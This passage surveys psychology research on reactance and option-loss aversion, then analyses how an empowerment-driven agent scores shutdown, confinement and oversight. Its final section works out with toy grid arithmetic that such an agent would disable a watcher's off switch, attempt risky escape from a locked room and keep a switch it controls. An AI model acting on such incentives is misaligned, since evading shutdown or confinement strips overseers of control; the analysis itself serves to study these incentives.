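When students could choose freely, they picked an average level of 4.34, so they hardly wanted the option that the strangers removed. Under the restriction, the average fell to 3.50, and 41 of the 51 students chose lower levels on average. They had some financial reason to do so, since a student who went from level 5 to level 3 kept 17 more units. A few may also have treated the stranger's request as an excuse to be selfish. But the same money was available in the free decisions, and the students had mostly turned it down.

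After the scan, students rated how strongly various thoughts had influenced them. The researchers correlated these ratings with the drop in generosity:

| Thought | Correlation with the drop in generosity |
|---|---|
| "I understand" the request for a minimum | −.66 |
| The stranger distrusts me, and I dislike that | .60 |
| I want to use my remaining freedom all the more | .37 |
| Our payoffs should not be too far apart | −.20 (not significant) |

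Rudorf and colleagues combined the ratings for distrust and lack of understanding into a single score, which alone accounted for 51 per cent of the variation in how much students' generosity fell. Adding anger, unhappiness or the wish to use one's remaining freedom did not improve the model once the researchers allowed for the extra complexity. The wish to restore a freedom is central to Brehm's theory, so this result favours distrust over reactance as an explanation of who resists.

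This result doesn't show that distrust explains the whole reaction. Every student faced the same restriction, so it couldn't account for the differences between them, however much it contributed to the average drop. This analysis couldn't detect a dislike of control that all the students shared equally. The ratings also came after the decisions, and a student who had just been stingy to a stranger might like to think the stranger had been distrustful first. The distrust statement also combines two questions, whether the stranger was distrustful and whether the student disliked it.

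The other half of the score is ambiguous because a student who doesn't understand why someone would ask for a minimum may feel distrusted, or may think the request unreasonable. Lack of understanding had the strongest correlation of the four, and it could be evidence that people resist restrictions they consider unfair. The statement about payoffs can't resolve this, because it concerns fair shares of the money, not whether the stranger was entitled to restrict the choice.

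The brain scans helped to explain differences between students that the ratings did not, but they did not identify the motive. A region at the side of the brain that helps to redirect attention was more active when students made restricted decisions, whether or not they reacted against the restriction. In students whose generosity fell further, this region's activity became more closely coupled with activity in a frontal region involved in self-control. Adding this coupling to the model raised the share of differences it explained from 51 to 60 per cent. Both regions are involved in many other kinds of decision, so the coupling could accompany resentment of distrust, unfairness or control.

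### A landlord who gives his reasons

*Legitimate vs. illegitimate restrictions* (Sittenthaler, Steindl and Jonas, 2015) tested whether a justification makes a restriction easier to accept. Brehm had expected even a well-justified loss of freedom to arouse reactance, while research on fairness had found that people more readily accept decisions from authorities they consider legitimate.

Fifty-seven students in Salzburg imagined phoning a landlord about a flat near the university. In the illegitimate version, he interrupted to say he wouldn't let it to a student, then hung up. In the legitimate version, he also refused, but apologised and explained that earlier student tenants had caused him trouble. A control group imagined getting the flat. Finger sensors recorded the students' heart rate while they read the story and while they answered questions about it.

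The explanation made almost no difference to what students reported. On a five-point scale, they rated their experience of reactance at 3.84 without the explanation and 3.78 with it, compared with 2.19 in the control group. Their anger and intentions to retaliate (for instance, by posting a bad review of the landlord) were also similar with and without it.

Their heart rates followed different courses. This table shows the average rise above each group's resting rate, in beats per minute.

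| Landlord's behaviour | While reading | While answering questions |
|---|---|---|
| Refused and hung up | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| Refused and explained | 1.3 | 3.8 |
| Offered the flat | 0.5 | 1.3 |

The curt refusal raised students' heart rates at once. The explained refusal had no clear effect at first, but by the time the students were answering questions, their heart rates had risen as much as the other group's. Sittenthaler and colleagues suggest that people react automatically to an unjustified restriction but resent a justified one only after thinking about it. They might, for example, reason that they would be excellent tenants. A simpler explanation is that the second group had more to read and think about. The later differences from the control group also fell just short of statistical significance.

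The equal anger is weak evidence that people resent restrictions regardless of the reason, and so dislike control in itself. The researchers didn't check whether students found the explained refusal legitimate, and many may not have, since the landlord was turning them down because of what other students had done. His explanation also all but told them that he expected students to damage the flat. Someone who resents distrust would be at least as angry with him as with a landlord who simply hung up.

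Another problem is that the control group got the flat. The other two groups lost somewhere to live as well as a choice, and losing the flat could have made them angry by itself. A better comparison would have included students who lost the flat because another applicant signed first or a pipe flooded the kitchen.

### When the rule is certain

Whether people expect a restriction to last also affects how they respond. Schumpe and Leander cite 2012 work by Laurin and colleagues, who found more reactance just before a restriction took effect than afterwards. Granulo and his colleagues later found the same pattern with smoking bans and speed limits.

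Schumpe and Leander link this finding to a theory of effort that Brehm developed in the 1980s, in which people try hardest when a goal is important and difficult but still possible. Protest might still stop a planned ban, but once a ban is in force it may look impossible to remove, and people then have no reason to try.

This makes it harder to treat resistance as a measure of how much people dislike control. A law controls people at least as much in its second year as in the month before it begins, so if people reacted simply to the amount of control, they should react most once the law applies to them. But a person can stop fighting a rule and still hate it. Effort theory predicts only that people will stop fighting, so it explains petitions and protests better than changes of opinion. If people come to see a rule's benefits, as Granulo and his colleagues propose, their dislike may fade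 too.

### Forbidden acts as better means

Schumpe and Leander offer a different explanation of why people want what they can't have. Their theory, which builds on earlier work about goals, treats the mind as a network linking goals with the acts that serve them. The stronger the link between an act and a goal, the more effective the act seems. The theory assumes that the total strength of an act's links is limited, so an act that serves two goals seems less effective for each. For example, someone who cycles both to get to work and to keep fit should consider cycling slightly less effective for fitness than someone who cycles only for exercise.

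By contrast, an act seems to serve one goal better when it harms another. This is supposed to explain why Miami's banned detergent seemed better at cleaning. Schumpe and Leander's example is chocolate chip ice cream, which seems more enjoyable the worse it is for one's diet. Similarly, a teenager at a party may expect more fun from a drug because taking it would break her parents' rules.

An act's drawbacks could therefore make it more attractive as a way of asserting autonomy, but only if autonomy is the person's goal. The theory predicts that a teenager who breaks a curfew mainly to run her own life will see it as a better way to do so because it will upset her parents. If she breaks it to see a friend, the same drawback should make seeing the friend seem more enjoyable. The theory predicts defiance in both cases, but she is seeking independence only in the first.

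Schumpe and Leander's evidence for this mechanism is suggestive. In a pilot study by Schumpe, people who were loosely committed to a harmful behaviour became less willing to engage in it after reading about its harms, while strongly committed people became more willing. Schumpe and Leander also cite a finding that age restrictions make video games more appealing to the children they are supposed to protect. But children can also learn from a high age rating which games are the most violent, and that information may be what attracts them.

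The mechanism doesn't require another person to forbid anything. If a dieter sets her own diet, ice cream should still become more appealing to her. This makes the theory a better explanation of why forbidden things attract people than of why people turn against whoever forbids them. It gives no obvious reason why workers give less when an employer imposes a minimum but not when the experimenters do, since both minimums rule out the same selfish choices.

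The theory predicts that if people defy a rule because the forbidden act serves some goal, giving them another way to reach that goal should make defiance less appealing. In experiments by Schumpe and other colleagues, thrill-seekers became less willing to support political violence after learning of a peaceful but exciting way to pursue the same cause. This approach would suit Tomasz, who only needed time to finish his bid. Dina would need a substitute that gave her a say in the decision.

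### An order with nothing behind it

To show that people dislike control in itself, an experimenter would need someone to impose a restriction that takes away nothing they value, implies no doubt about them and treats them fairly. Sensenig and Brehm came close in 1968, when a stranger with no reason to distrust the women in their study ordered them to argue for the side they already favoured. Only the women who expected four more orders clearly reacted, and they stood to lose four real choices. That looks more like resistance to losing freedoms than to being commanded.

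The money games provide weak evidence that people dislike control in itself. In the Bern experiment, students who wanted to use their remaining freedom reacted more strongly, as this explanation predicts. But that wish was not significantly related to students' reactions after accounting for how far each student felt distrusted and failed to understand the request.

Distrust is the explanation with the most direct support. Workers and students named it themselves, and employers who imposed a minimum did expect less. It also explains why people cut their transfers over a restriction that cost them almost nothing, since a generous person can infer from even a trivial minimum that someone thought it necessary.

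The evidence that people resist unfairness comes from the students who couldn't understand the stranger's request, and from the slower rise in heart rate when the landlord explained himself. In a version of the game with informal agreements, economists also found that the hidden cost of a minimum disappears when the minimum binds both players. People may accept such a rule because it is fair. But a rule also shows less distrust when it binds the person who imposes it, so distrust could explain that result too.

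## Do people overpay to keep options open?

People also hold on to options that nobody is trying to take from them, when there is no one to distrust or accuse of unfairness. A student who doubts she will ever become a poet may keep taking poetry classes because she will lose her place if she stops. This is sensible if she might change her mind. It is option-loss aversion if she gives up more to keep the option than it is worth to her, and an outsider can rarely tell how much that is.

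### Three shrinking doors

Shin and Ariely (2004), in *Keeping Doors Open*, used a computer game in which they controlled what each option was worth. The player has 100 clicks and sees three doors, each leading to a room. Clicking on a door moves the player into that room but earns nothing. Clicking inside the room earns a random amount of real money. In the first experiment, every room paid an average of 3 cents a click, though payoffs varied more in some rooms than in others. Players had to learn this by playing.

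The doors stayed open throughout for some of the 157 participants. For the rest, each click shrank the two doors they weren't using by a fifteenth of their original width. One click on a shrunken door restored it to full size, but a door left alone for 15 clicks disappeared permanently.

Players with permanent doors switched rooms 7.47 times on average, while players with vanishing doors switched 16.70 times. A player can keep all three doors open to the end by switching every seven clicks, or about 14 times in total, so the average player with vanishing doors switched often enough to keep them all open.

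The most profitable strategy was to pick any room and stay there, which would earn about $2.97. Players with permanent doors earned 8 per cent less than that and players with vanishing doors earned 14 per cent less, so the threat of losing a door cost the average player about 18 cents.

Players with permanent doors switched most in their first ten clicks, when they knew least about the rooms, while players with vanishing doors switched most in the next ten, when they first risked losing a door. In the last ten clicks, players with vanishing doors still switched more than players with permanent ones (1.27 times, compared with 0.75), although they had little time left to use any door they had saved.

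### What a door is worth

The players didn't know that the rooms paid the same, so some of this switching may have been worth the money. A simpler game shows how to work out a door's value.

Suppose a player has ten clicks left in a room that always pays 3 cents. Another door is about to vanish. The room behind it pays either 1 cent on every click or 5 cents on every click, and the two are equally likely. Staying put earns 30 cents. Trying the door has two possible results:

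- If the new room pays 5 cents, the player spends one click on the door and earns 45 cents with the other nine.
- If it pays 1 cent, the player spends one click on the door, earns 1 cent, spends another click going back, and earns 21 cents with the remaining seven. The total is 22 cents.

The average is 33.5 cents, which is 3.5 cents more than staying put. The door's rational option value is therefore 3.5 cents, the most that a player who cares only about average winnings should pay to stop it from vanishing. The door has this value because the player can find out which kind of room it leads to and then choose between the rooms, even though the new room pays no more on average than the old one. Donkers and Dellaert (2024) apply the same reasoning to shoppers who can buy a set of products now and pick one later, when they know more about what they want.

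If the player already knows that the new room also pays 3 cents, moving there would teach them nothing and waste a click. The door is therefore worth nothing, and any payment to save it is too much.

An unknown door is also worth less when fewer clicks remain. With five clicks left, trying it earns 13.5 cents on average, compared with 15 cents for staying at the current door.

People sometimes make these decisions well. The economists List and Haigh asked students and professional traders to choose between investing now and waiting, and found that both groups behaved broadly as the rational theory of options predicts.

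### Paying for doors known to be equal

In their second experiment, Shin and Ariely varied what players knew. They gave 105 people 50 clicks each, in three rooms that all paid an average of 6 cents. Some players started with no information, and some played a practice game first. Others learned in advance that the three averages were identical and saw a graph of how the payoffs varied.

Players with more information switched less overall, but vanishing doors still made people switch more, and the size of that effect didn't differ significantly with how much they knew. This is the study's best evidence of overpayment, since keeping a door open has no value to someone who knows that all the rooms pay the same on average. A possible exception is a player who enjoyed occasional large prizes and was looking for the room that offered them.

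Some players left a room, clicked once in another and came back, using three clicks to see a single payoff. Shin and Ariely called this "pecking" and considered it irrational. It was rare, but more common when doors could vanish (0.36 times per player) than when they couldn't (0.07).

In a third experiment, with 86 people, some players also paid a 3-cent fee for each switch. Players with vanishing doors switched an average of 13.26 times and those with permanent doors 5.36 times, counting players with and without the fee together. Shin and Ariely concluded that people want to keep doors open even when the cost is obvious and twice as high. But their list of payoffs gives an average of 10 cents a click for this experiment, so the fee would have raised the cost of a switch by only 30 per cent. The fee also seems to have reduced the average from 10.8 switches to 6.65, although the difference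 fell just short of statistical significance. Players may have been more sensitive to price than Shin and Ariely suggest.

### A door that reopens for free

People might save doors because they want flexibility or because they dislike losing things. Shin and Ariely tried to separate these motives in their last experiment by letting some players bring back a door after it had vanished. Pressing a button where the door had been reopened it and took the player straight into the room. Depending on the group, this cost nothing, 6 cents or 30 cents.

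When reopening is free, a vanished door is as useful as an open one, because clicking the button has the same effect as clicking the door. Players who only want flexibility should therefore let doors vanish, while players who dislike seeing them disappear should keep saving them. The experiment had 91 participants in five groups, and the rooms now paid different averages of 2.5, 3 and 3.5 cents.

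| Doors | Average number of switches |
|---|---|
| Always open | 6.06 |
| Vanish, but reopen for free | 10.38 |
| Vanish, but reopen for 6 cents | 13.00 |
| Vanish, but reopen for 30 cents | 12.12 |
| Vanish for good | 12.76 |

Players who could reopen doors for free switched doors significantly more than players whose doors were always open, though both groups had the same flexibility. They didn't switch significantly less than players whose doors vanished for good. Shin and Ariely concluded that aversion to loss was a stronger motive than the desire for flexibility.

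The comparison with permanent doors supports them, but the comparison with doors that vanished for good is less convincing. With only about 20 people in each group, a failure to find a difference doesn't show that there was none. Making reopening free removed about a third of the extra switching, so a wish for flexibility could explain part of the effect. If it did, switching should have risen with the price of reopening. It didn't rise steadily, but a modest trend could easily go undetected in groups this small.

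Shin and Ariely don't report how often players used the button. Players who never let a door vanish would never have seen one come back, and may have assumed from everyday experience that neglected things are hard to recover. Players could also have taken a shrinking door to mean that the point of the game was to save it. Shin and Ariely found that making the disappearance more or less eye-catching had no observable effect, but even an inconspicuous warning can give people that idea.

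The second experiment provides further evidence for attachment, because players were four times as likely to give up first on a room they had tried less. But people probably also click more in rooms they like, which could explain the same result.

### The same options, reached by losing some

In *Loss Aversion in Riskless Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1991) propose that people judge what they get against a reference point, such as what they already have, and that losses from that point affect them more than gains do. Psychologists call this greater sensitivity to losses "loss aversion."

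Suppose one player starts with two doors, and another starts with three and loses one. Both can now enter the same two rooms, which gives each of them one bit of choice. But the player who lost a door feels worse off, because she compares two doors with three. A score based only on current options would be the same for both players, so an artificial agent that used it would have no reference point unless something else supplied one.

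Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1991), in *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias*, describe an experiment that isolates the effect of already owning something. The experimenters gave some of 77 students a coffee mug and asked at what prices they would sell it. They asked other students, who had no mug, to choose between a mug and various sums of money. Both groups faced the same choice, since they would go home with either a mug or cash, but the typical owner wanted $7.12 for the mug, while the typical chooser valued it at $3.12. Students who had to buy a mug with their own money would typically pay $2.87. This was close to the choosers' figure, so the gap between selling and buying prices came mainly from owners' reluctance to give up the mug.

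The door game has no equivalent of the choosers. Showing loss aversion in this stricter sense would also require players who start with two doors and can pay to add a third. If they paid less to gain a door than others paid to keep one, the reference point would explain the difference. Shin and Ariely acknowledge that they are describing a general reluctance to give things up, which doesn't depend on comparing losses with gains.

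Loss aversion may also be less general than is often assumed. Lejarraga (2019) cites work by Ert and Erev that found loss aversion is unlikely to appear when people get feedback on their decisions. Players of the door game get this feedback after every click.

A threatened loss may also make people search more. Lejarraga and Hertwig (2016), in *How the threat of losses makes people explore more than the promise of gains*, found that most people sample more before deciding when they might lose money than when they can only gain it. If a shrinking door has a similar effect, some of the extra switching was a search for information rather than an attempt to save the door. Switching would still be no wiser for players who already knew that the rooms paid the same.

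### Nine doors and three casinos

Other researchers have replicated the main result, but their experiments suggest that people waste less on keeping options open when they can tell which ones are good.

Ejova, Navarro and Perfors (2009), in *When to Walk Away*, expected people to abandon doors more readily if there were more of them. They gave 32 people nine doors and 300 clicks. When the doors could vanish and all had the same average payoff, players typically kept four to six of them to the end and were still switching doors about four times in the last ten clicks. Having more doors hadn't made them much more willing to let any go.

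When the doors paid averages of 1, 3 or 5 points, players typically kept only one to three doors open and mostly abandoned the bad ones. Players whose doors all paid the same may have kept switching in search of a difference that didn't exist. However, each group had only eight people, and they used very different strategies.

In *Foraging for Alternatives*, Neth, Engelmann and Mayrhofer (2014) varied what players expected. They had 63 students play in three imaginary casinos, each with three rooms. According to rumour, the slot machines in one casino paid more the longer a player stayed, those in another paid less, and those in the third paid the same. In fact, staying longer did not affect the payouts in any casino.

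In the casino with supposedly stable machines, players switched rooms 5.5 times when all rooms stayed open and 8.9 times when neglected rooms closed. The extra switches used about 3 per cent of a player's clicks. The threat of closure had a larger effect where players expected machines to run down, which makes sense because they would need other rooms later. But it also increased switching where they expected machines to improve, although other rooms should have mattered less there.

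Neth and colleagues argue that even this may be a sensible habit, because outside the laboratory a good option may not stay good. They think a desire for flexibility may also play a part. Their argument explains why people might have such a habit, but someone who applies it where it doesn't help is still overpaying.

### Options that change while people watch

If payoffs change, a poor option may be worth keeping in case it improves. Navarro, Tran and Baz (2018), in *Aversion to Option Loss in a Restless Bandit Task*, tested this with 400 people in one experiment and 300 in another. Participants chose 50 times between six buttons, each of which paid points straight away. Someone who chose a poor button to save it gave up only the difference between its payoff and a better button's, rather than a whole turn's winnings as in the door game. Depending on the group, the buttons' average payoffs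 stayed fixed, drifted slowly or drifted fast. For some participants, a button vanished if they ignored it for 15 turns, and a counter showed how many turns it had left.

Navarro and colleagues compared people with a standard learning model, which estimates each option's reward and how uncertain that estimate is, then tends to choose the options most likely to be best. The model chose good options about as often as people did when options couldn't vanish. When options could vanish, people chose good options less often than the model and typically had three or four options left at the end, compared with the model's one or two.

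The model ignores the counters and doesn't plan ahead, so a perfect player might also keep more options than the model does. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the threat changed people's strategy, but weaker evidence that the new strategy was a mistake. A mistake seems more likely where payoffs were fixed, because a bad option would never improve. In the last five turns of the first experiment, people in the fixed-payoff groups chose one of the two best options 96 per cent of the time if options couldn't vanish, but 82 per cent if they could. Some of that drop is unavoidable, since even the model did worse when it could lose options.

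People adjusted only slightly to how fast payoffs changed. In the first experiment, they had an average of 4.6 options available over the game when payoffs were fixed and 5.2 when they changed fast. This pattern did not appear in the second experiment. People kept fewer options in their second and third games, so they seem to have learned from experience, though never enough to match the model. They also had little reason to be careful, since everyone received $1.70 regardless of score.

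Waiting until the last moment is the most efficient way to save an option, because each rescue lasts another 15 turns. But compared with the model, people were increasingly drawn to an option as its counter ran down, even when it was in no immediate danger. Navarro and colleagues suggest that people may treat a falling counter as a growing risk, feel that the options belong to them, or keep spare options because they know they can't plan very far ahead. Only the last explanation would make keeping extra options a reasonable precaution.

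Stronger incentives may not stop people from overpaying to keep options open. In *Investigations of sales representatives’ valuation of options*, Bonney, Plouffe and Brady (2016) ran three experiments modelled on the door game. Salespeople valued keeping options available more than people in other jobs did, especially if their pay was incentive-based.

### Losing an option without being told no

Reactance and option-loss aversion can both make someone try hard to keep an option she hardly uses, but option-loss aversion doesn't require anyone to oppose her. In the door game, a fixed rule closes the doors, and nobody forbids the player to enter a room. Players still respond to the loss, whereas workers in Falk and Kosfeld's money game stopped reacting to a minimum transfer when no employer had chosen it.

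Option-loss aversion doesn't require anger either, since a player can calmly click on a shrinking door to keep it. Some players may have been annoyed, but none of these experiments measured anger. Brehm's theory of reactance also allows for threats that don't come from another person, so it could cover some of the same cases. Researchers could test for reactance by telling some players that another participant had chosen to make their doors vanish, then checking whether those players tried harder to keep them.

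Reactance should also make a threatened option more attractive, as it did for the fourth-graders who came to like the forbidden toy more, whereas loss aversion only has to make the option harder to give up. Kahneman and colleagues describe a study in which experimenters gave pens to half of a class, then offered everyone a choice between a pen and two chocolate bars. Of the students who already had a pen, 56 per cent chose the pen, compared with 24 per cent of the others, but the students with pens had not rated them as any more attractive.

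## How does an empowerment-driven agent score shutdown, confinement and oversight?

Anyone who knows an empowerment-driven agent's actions, its sensors and the rules of its world can calculate the value of any of its options in bits, including the option of staying switched on. We can't do this for a person trying to keep an option from disappearing. The results don't always show an agent that puts avoiding shutdown above everything else. Such an agent can be indifferent to a permanent watcher, risk shutdown to get out of a small locked room, and overlook a shutdown that is only five steps away.

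### A message to a later self

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), took their definition from the mathematics of communication. A telephone line carries messages from a sender to a receiver, and its channel capacity is the most information that can get through when the sender uses the best possible code. To define empowerment, they treated the agent's body and surroundings as the line. The agent sends a message by acting, and receives it through its own sensors a few steps later. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

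$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a)} \sum_{a,\,s} p(a)\,p(s \mid a)\,\log_2 \frac{p(s \mid a)}{\sum_{a'} p(a')\,p(s \mid a')}$$

- *a* is a sequence of *n* actions, where *n* is the horizon.
- *s* is what the agent's sensors register after the last of those actions.
- *p*(*s*|*a*) is the probability of the reading *s* if the agent carries out *a* from its current situation. The world fixes these probabilities.
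- *p*(*a*) is how often the sender would use each sequence.
- The sum below the line, in which *a*′ runs through all the sequences, is the overall probability of *s*.
- "Max" means choosing the *p*(*a*) that makes the total as large as possible.

The fraction is the probability of a reading after a particular sequence, divided by the overall probability of that reading. When every sequence leads to the same reading, the fraction equals 1, its logarithm equals 0, and the agent has no empowerment. According to *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026), this can happen even in a deterministic world.

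Two simplifications in this definition affect how the agent scores shutdown. The formula counts only the sensor reading at the end of a sequence of actions. The agent also has to choose the whole sequence in advance, without adjusting it in response to what it senses.

### Twenty-five cells and a locked room

Klyubin and colleagues illustrate the measure with an endless square grid. The agent again has five actions (four moves and staying put) and always senses its position. In *n* steps it can reach 2*n*² + 2*n* + 1 cells. With a horizon of 3, its 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 possible action sequences lead to 25 cells. The scores below for locks, switches, watchers and timers on this grid are illustrative arithmetic, not experimental results.

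Every move has a certain result, so *p*(*s*|*a*) is 1 for the cell where a sequence ends and 0 for all the others. The formula then reduces to the average of log₂(1/*p*(*s*)), where *p*(*s*) is the overall probability of ending in cell *s*. That average is largest when all the cells are equally likely. Picking each of the 125 sequences with equal probability would favour some cells over others, because 13 sequences bring the agent back to where it started and only one takes it three cells north. The best *p*(*a*) therefore gives more weight to sequences that end in the rarer cells, so that each cell has a probability of 1/25. The score is then log₂ 25, or 4.64 bits.

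If someone locks the agent in a two-by-two room, it can reach all four cells within three steps, so it scores log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If someone switches it off permanently, all 125 sequences have the same result, so it scores log₂ 1, or 0 bits. Klyubin and colleagues suggest treating death this way, so that all of an agent's actions have the same effect once a predator has eaten it. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) applies the same reasoning to any terminal state. Confinement therefore lowers the agent's score by 2.64 bits, and shutdown lowers it by another 2.

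### Choosing a move

The agent doesn't draw its actions from the *p*(*a*) that achieves the maximum. As Papala, Polani and Tiomkin stress in *Decentralized Traffic Flow Optimization Through Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), that distribution describes only what the agent could do. Instead, the agent calculates the empowerment of each state it could enter next and moves to the one with the highest score, breaking ties at random. If the door of the two-by-two room would lock behind it, an agent on the threshold stays out, because its empowerment would be 2 bits inside and about 4.64 bits outside.

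When an action could have several results, Papala and colleagues average the results' scores, weighted by probability. Suppose the locked-up agent can attempt an escape that is equally likely to succeed or to end in permanent shutdown. Shutdown scores 0 bits, the lowest possible score, so the attempt averages 0.5 × 4.64 = 2.32 bits, more than the 2 bits for staying in the room. Because shutdown is only 2 bits below the room, the agent would keep choosing escape until the risk of shutdown passed 57 per cent.

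An agent that only maximised empowerment would be of little use for a particular task. In *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, Catenacci Volpi and Polani therefore count only mixtures of action sequences whose average reward meets a set minimum. If the agent's task lay to the north of the grid, including too many trips south in the mixture would bring the average below that minimum. So committing to a goal can reduce an agent's empowerment even when nobody restricts the agent.

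### A watcher with a switch

In the shutdown case, the agent is back on the open grid, but a person can switch it off permanently. After shutdown, its sensors give the same reading, "off", wherever it stopped. The effect on the agent's score depends on how the person uses the switch.

| Situation, with a horizon of 3 | Possible outcomes | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|
| No watcher | 25 cells | 4.64 |
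| Watcher who never intervenes | 25 cells | 4.64 |
| 10 per cent chance of shutdown, whatever the agent does | 25 cells, or "off" by chance | 4.18 |
| Shutdown if the agent enters any of five cells | 20 cells and "off" | 4.39 |
| A switch that only the agent can press | 25 cells and "off" | 4.70 |
| Already off | "Off" | 0 |

A watcher who never intervenes doesn't change any probability in the empowerment formula, so the agent's score is the same with or without the watcher, even if the watcher could switch the agent off at any moment. This holds only if the agent's model of the world correctly predicts that the watcher won't intervene. An agent that wrongly expected to be switched off would calculate a lower score.

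In the third row, a watcher switches the agent off within three steps in one case out of ten, whatever the agent does. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (Kiefer, 2025) expresses empowerment as the variety of outcomes minus the variation that the agent's actions don't determine. Adding "off" to the 25 cells raises the variety of outcomes slightly, from 4.64 to 4.65 bits. But 0.47 bits of that is uncertainty about the watcher, which the agent can't reduce. Subtracting it leaves an empowerment of 4.18 bits, or 90 per cent of 4.64.

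If the agent can disable this switch in one move, it gains 0.46 bits by doing so. Even if the chance of shutdown were only 1 per cent, the agent would still disable the switch, because that would gain it 0.05 bits, while moving to another cell would gain it nothing, since all the cells of an open grid have the same score. The formula contains no term for the watcher's reasons, which might include stopping the agent from causing a disaster.

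The agent loses less empowerment when shutdown follows a rule. In the fourth row, the watcher switches the agent off only if it enters one of five particular cells, each exactly three steps away. The rule removes five outcomes and adds one, "off", which leaves 21. The agent loses 0.25 bits, just over half of what it loses to the random watcher, although the rule covers a fifth of its destinations and the watcher always enforces it. The loss is smaller because the agent now determines whether it gets switched off, so "off" counts as an outcome it can bring about. If the rule covered a single cell, the other 24 cells and "off" would again make 25 outcomes, so the agent would lose nothing under the rule and gain nothing by disabling the switch.

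Giving the agent its own off switch raises its score to 4.70 bits, because being off is one more outcome it can choose. It would never press the switch, because being off scores 0. But it would lose 0.06 bits if someone took the switch away, so it has a reason to keep it. The agent is like Ruth, the employee who wanted an office key even though she never stayed late.

To score a switch correctly, the agent has to know who controls it. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (Tsiokos, 2026) shows how an error about control changes the score in a toy world where an outside schedule decides what happens. The agent has no choices there, so a correct model gives it 0 bits, but a model that treats the schedule as the agent's own choice gives it 1 bit. An agent that made the same mistake about a watcher's switch would give it the same 4.70 bits as its own switch and would have no reason to disable it.

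### What the horizon hides

These scores are all for an agent that looks three steps ahead. This table shows some of them at other horizons. In the pause, the agent can't move for the next two steps but is free afterwards.

| Horizon | Open grid | Two-step pause | Locked in a two-by-two room | Off permanently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.32 | 0 | 1.58 | 0 |
| 3 | 4.64 | 2.32 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 5 | 5.93 | 4.64 | 2.00 | 0 |
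| 100 | 14.30 | 14.24 | 2.00 | 0 |

An agent that looks only one step ahead scores a short pause the same as permanent shutdown, because both leave it with a single outcome. The pause lowers the agent's score from 5.93 to 4.64 bits at a horizon of 5 steps, but by only 0.06 bits at a horizon of 100. A far-sighted agent therefore has much less reason to avoid a technician who wants to stop it briefly. But it has more reason to avoid being locked in a small room, because the score there stays at 2 bits however far ahead the agent looks, while the score outside keeps rising with the horizon.

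A short-sighted agent can fail to detect that it is confined in a larger room. In the middle of a locked room seven cells wide, the agent can make any three moves without meeting a wall, so it scores 4.64 bits, the same as on the open grid, and would have no reason to leave. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, lists a similar practical problem with empowerment as a reward: an agent can settle in a fairly small area as long as it can switch between many states there.

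Permanent shutdown can also lie beyond the horizon. Suppose an agent with a horizon of 3 has a timer that will cut its power after ten more steps. For its first six moves, the agent scores every neighbouring cell at 4.64 bits, as if there were no timer. It has no reason to stop the timer, even if it could do so in one move. On the seventh move, every next state scores 0 unless the agent can still reach the timer and stop it. If the timer is too far away, all moves score the same and the agent picks one at random. It could still move around for four more steps, but this doesn't affect the score, because the formula uses only the reading at the end of the horizon.

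Lengthening the horizon would solve this problem, but if an agent has five actions, each extra step multiplies the number of action sequences by five. The agent has 3,125 sequences to consider at a horizon of 5 and nearly 10 million at a horizon of 10.

### Holes, lava and hunger

*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) describes simulations in which empowerment-driven agents faced traps and deadly hazards in a small world of blocks inspired by the game Minecraft. On each turn, an agent chose from twelve actions, including moving, picking up a block and putting one down. It looked 15 steps ahead and counted how many locations it could end up in. It had no task and no penalty for dying.

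One version of the agent couldn't climb. It usually stayed where it was, because digging would have trapped it in a hole. But its score for the surface included the places it could reach by digging, even though it had good reason never to use those options. An agent that could climb dug down freely and used the blocks to build staircases.

In a second experiment, a stream of lava cut the climbing agent off from most of its world. An agent next to lava dies, and its commands to move then have no effect. The agent usually took a block from one cell away from the stream, placed it over the middle of the lava and crossed without touching the lava. Picking up the block and placing it over the stream each increased the number of locations the agent could reach, so it could build the bridge by choosing the best next state each time, without planning the whole bridge.

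In the third experiment, lava spread from one corner, advancing every five turns. At first it blocked few locations and had little effect on the agent's behavior. The agent's scores began to drop around turn 10, and it responded more as the lava cut off more of its possible routes. Depending on the run, the agent ended up on an island in the lava, in underground tunnels, or behind a dam and trench that had stopped the flow.

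Building the dam is the closest of these to disabling a shutdown switch, because the agent removed the threat instead of avoiding it. But lava is easier to deal with than a person, because it spreads by fixed rules. A person who saw an agent tampering with the switch might use it at once.

Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022) tested an empowerment-driven agent that needed food to keep moving, in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*. With a horizon of 5, the agent moved between the middle of a room, where it could reach the most cells, and the food, which it visited when its energy was low. They also tested an agent with a horizon of 3 that balanced a pole on a moving cart, and its run ended if the pole tipped more than 36 degrees. It kept the pole close to upright, the position with the highest empowerment.

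In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026) placed food in two opposite corners of a five-by-five grid. Each source could run out and refill, and an agent with no energy left died. The corners are eight moves apart, but the empowerment-driven agent looked only five steps ahead. It went to one source and explored little beyond it. The researchers didn't try a horizon of 10, which would have brought the other source within range, because of the computation it required.

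Being stuck in traffic is a milder kind of confinement. In simulations by Papala and colleagues, a car close behind a slow one has few speeds to choose from, so its empowerment is low. When some of the cars chose their speeds based on empowerment, traffic as a whole flowed better in most cases.

These agents give death a low score because of the assumption that the dead can't act, so the low score isn't a finding. The simulations are more informative about how little else an agent needs to do things nobody designed it to do. The block-world agent built bridges and dams, even though it compared only its next states and estimated their scores roughly.

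### Noise, sensors and rough estimates

Unlike a real machine, the agent on the grid never has a move fail, always knows its position, and can check all 125 sequences.

Noise lowers an agent's score. If a fault sent the agent to a random neighbouring cell at every step, it would keep moving, but its actions would have no effect on where it went. It would score 0, the same as if it were off, and would have as much reason to avoid the fault as to avoid shutdown. An agent can also mistake its own ignorance for noise. Salge and colleagues point out that it may stay away from a place where its actions would work well, because it hasn't explored enough to predict their results.

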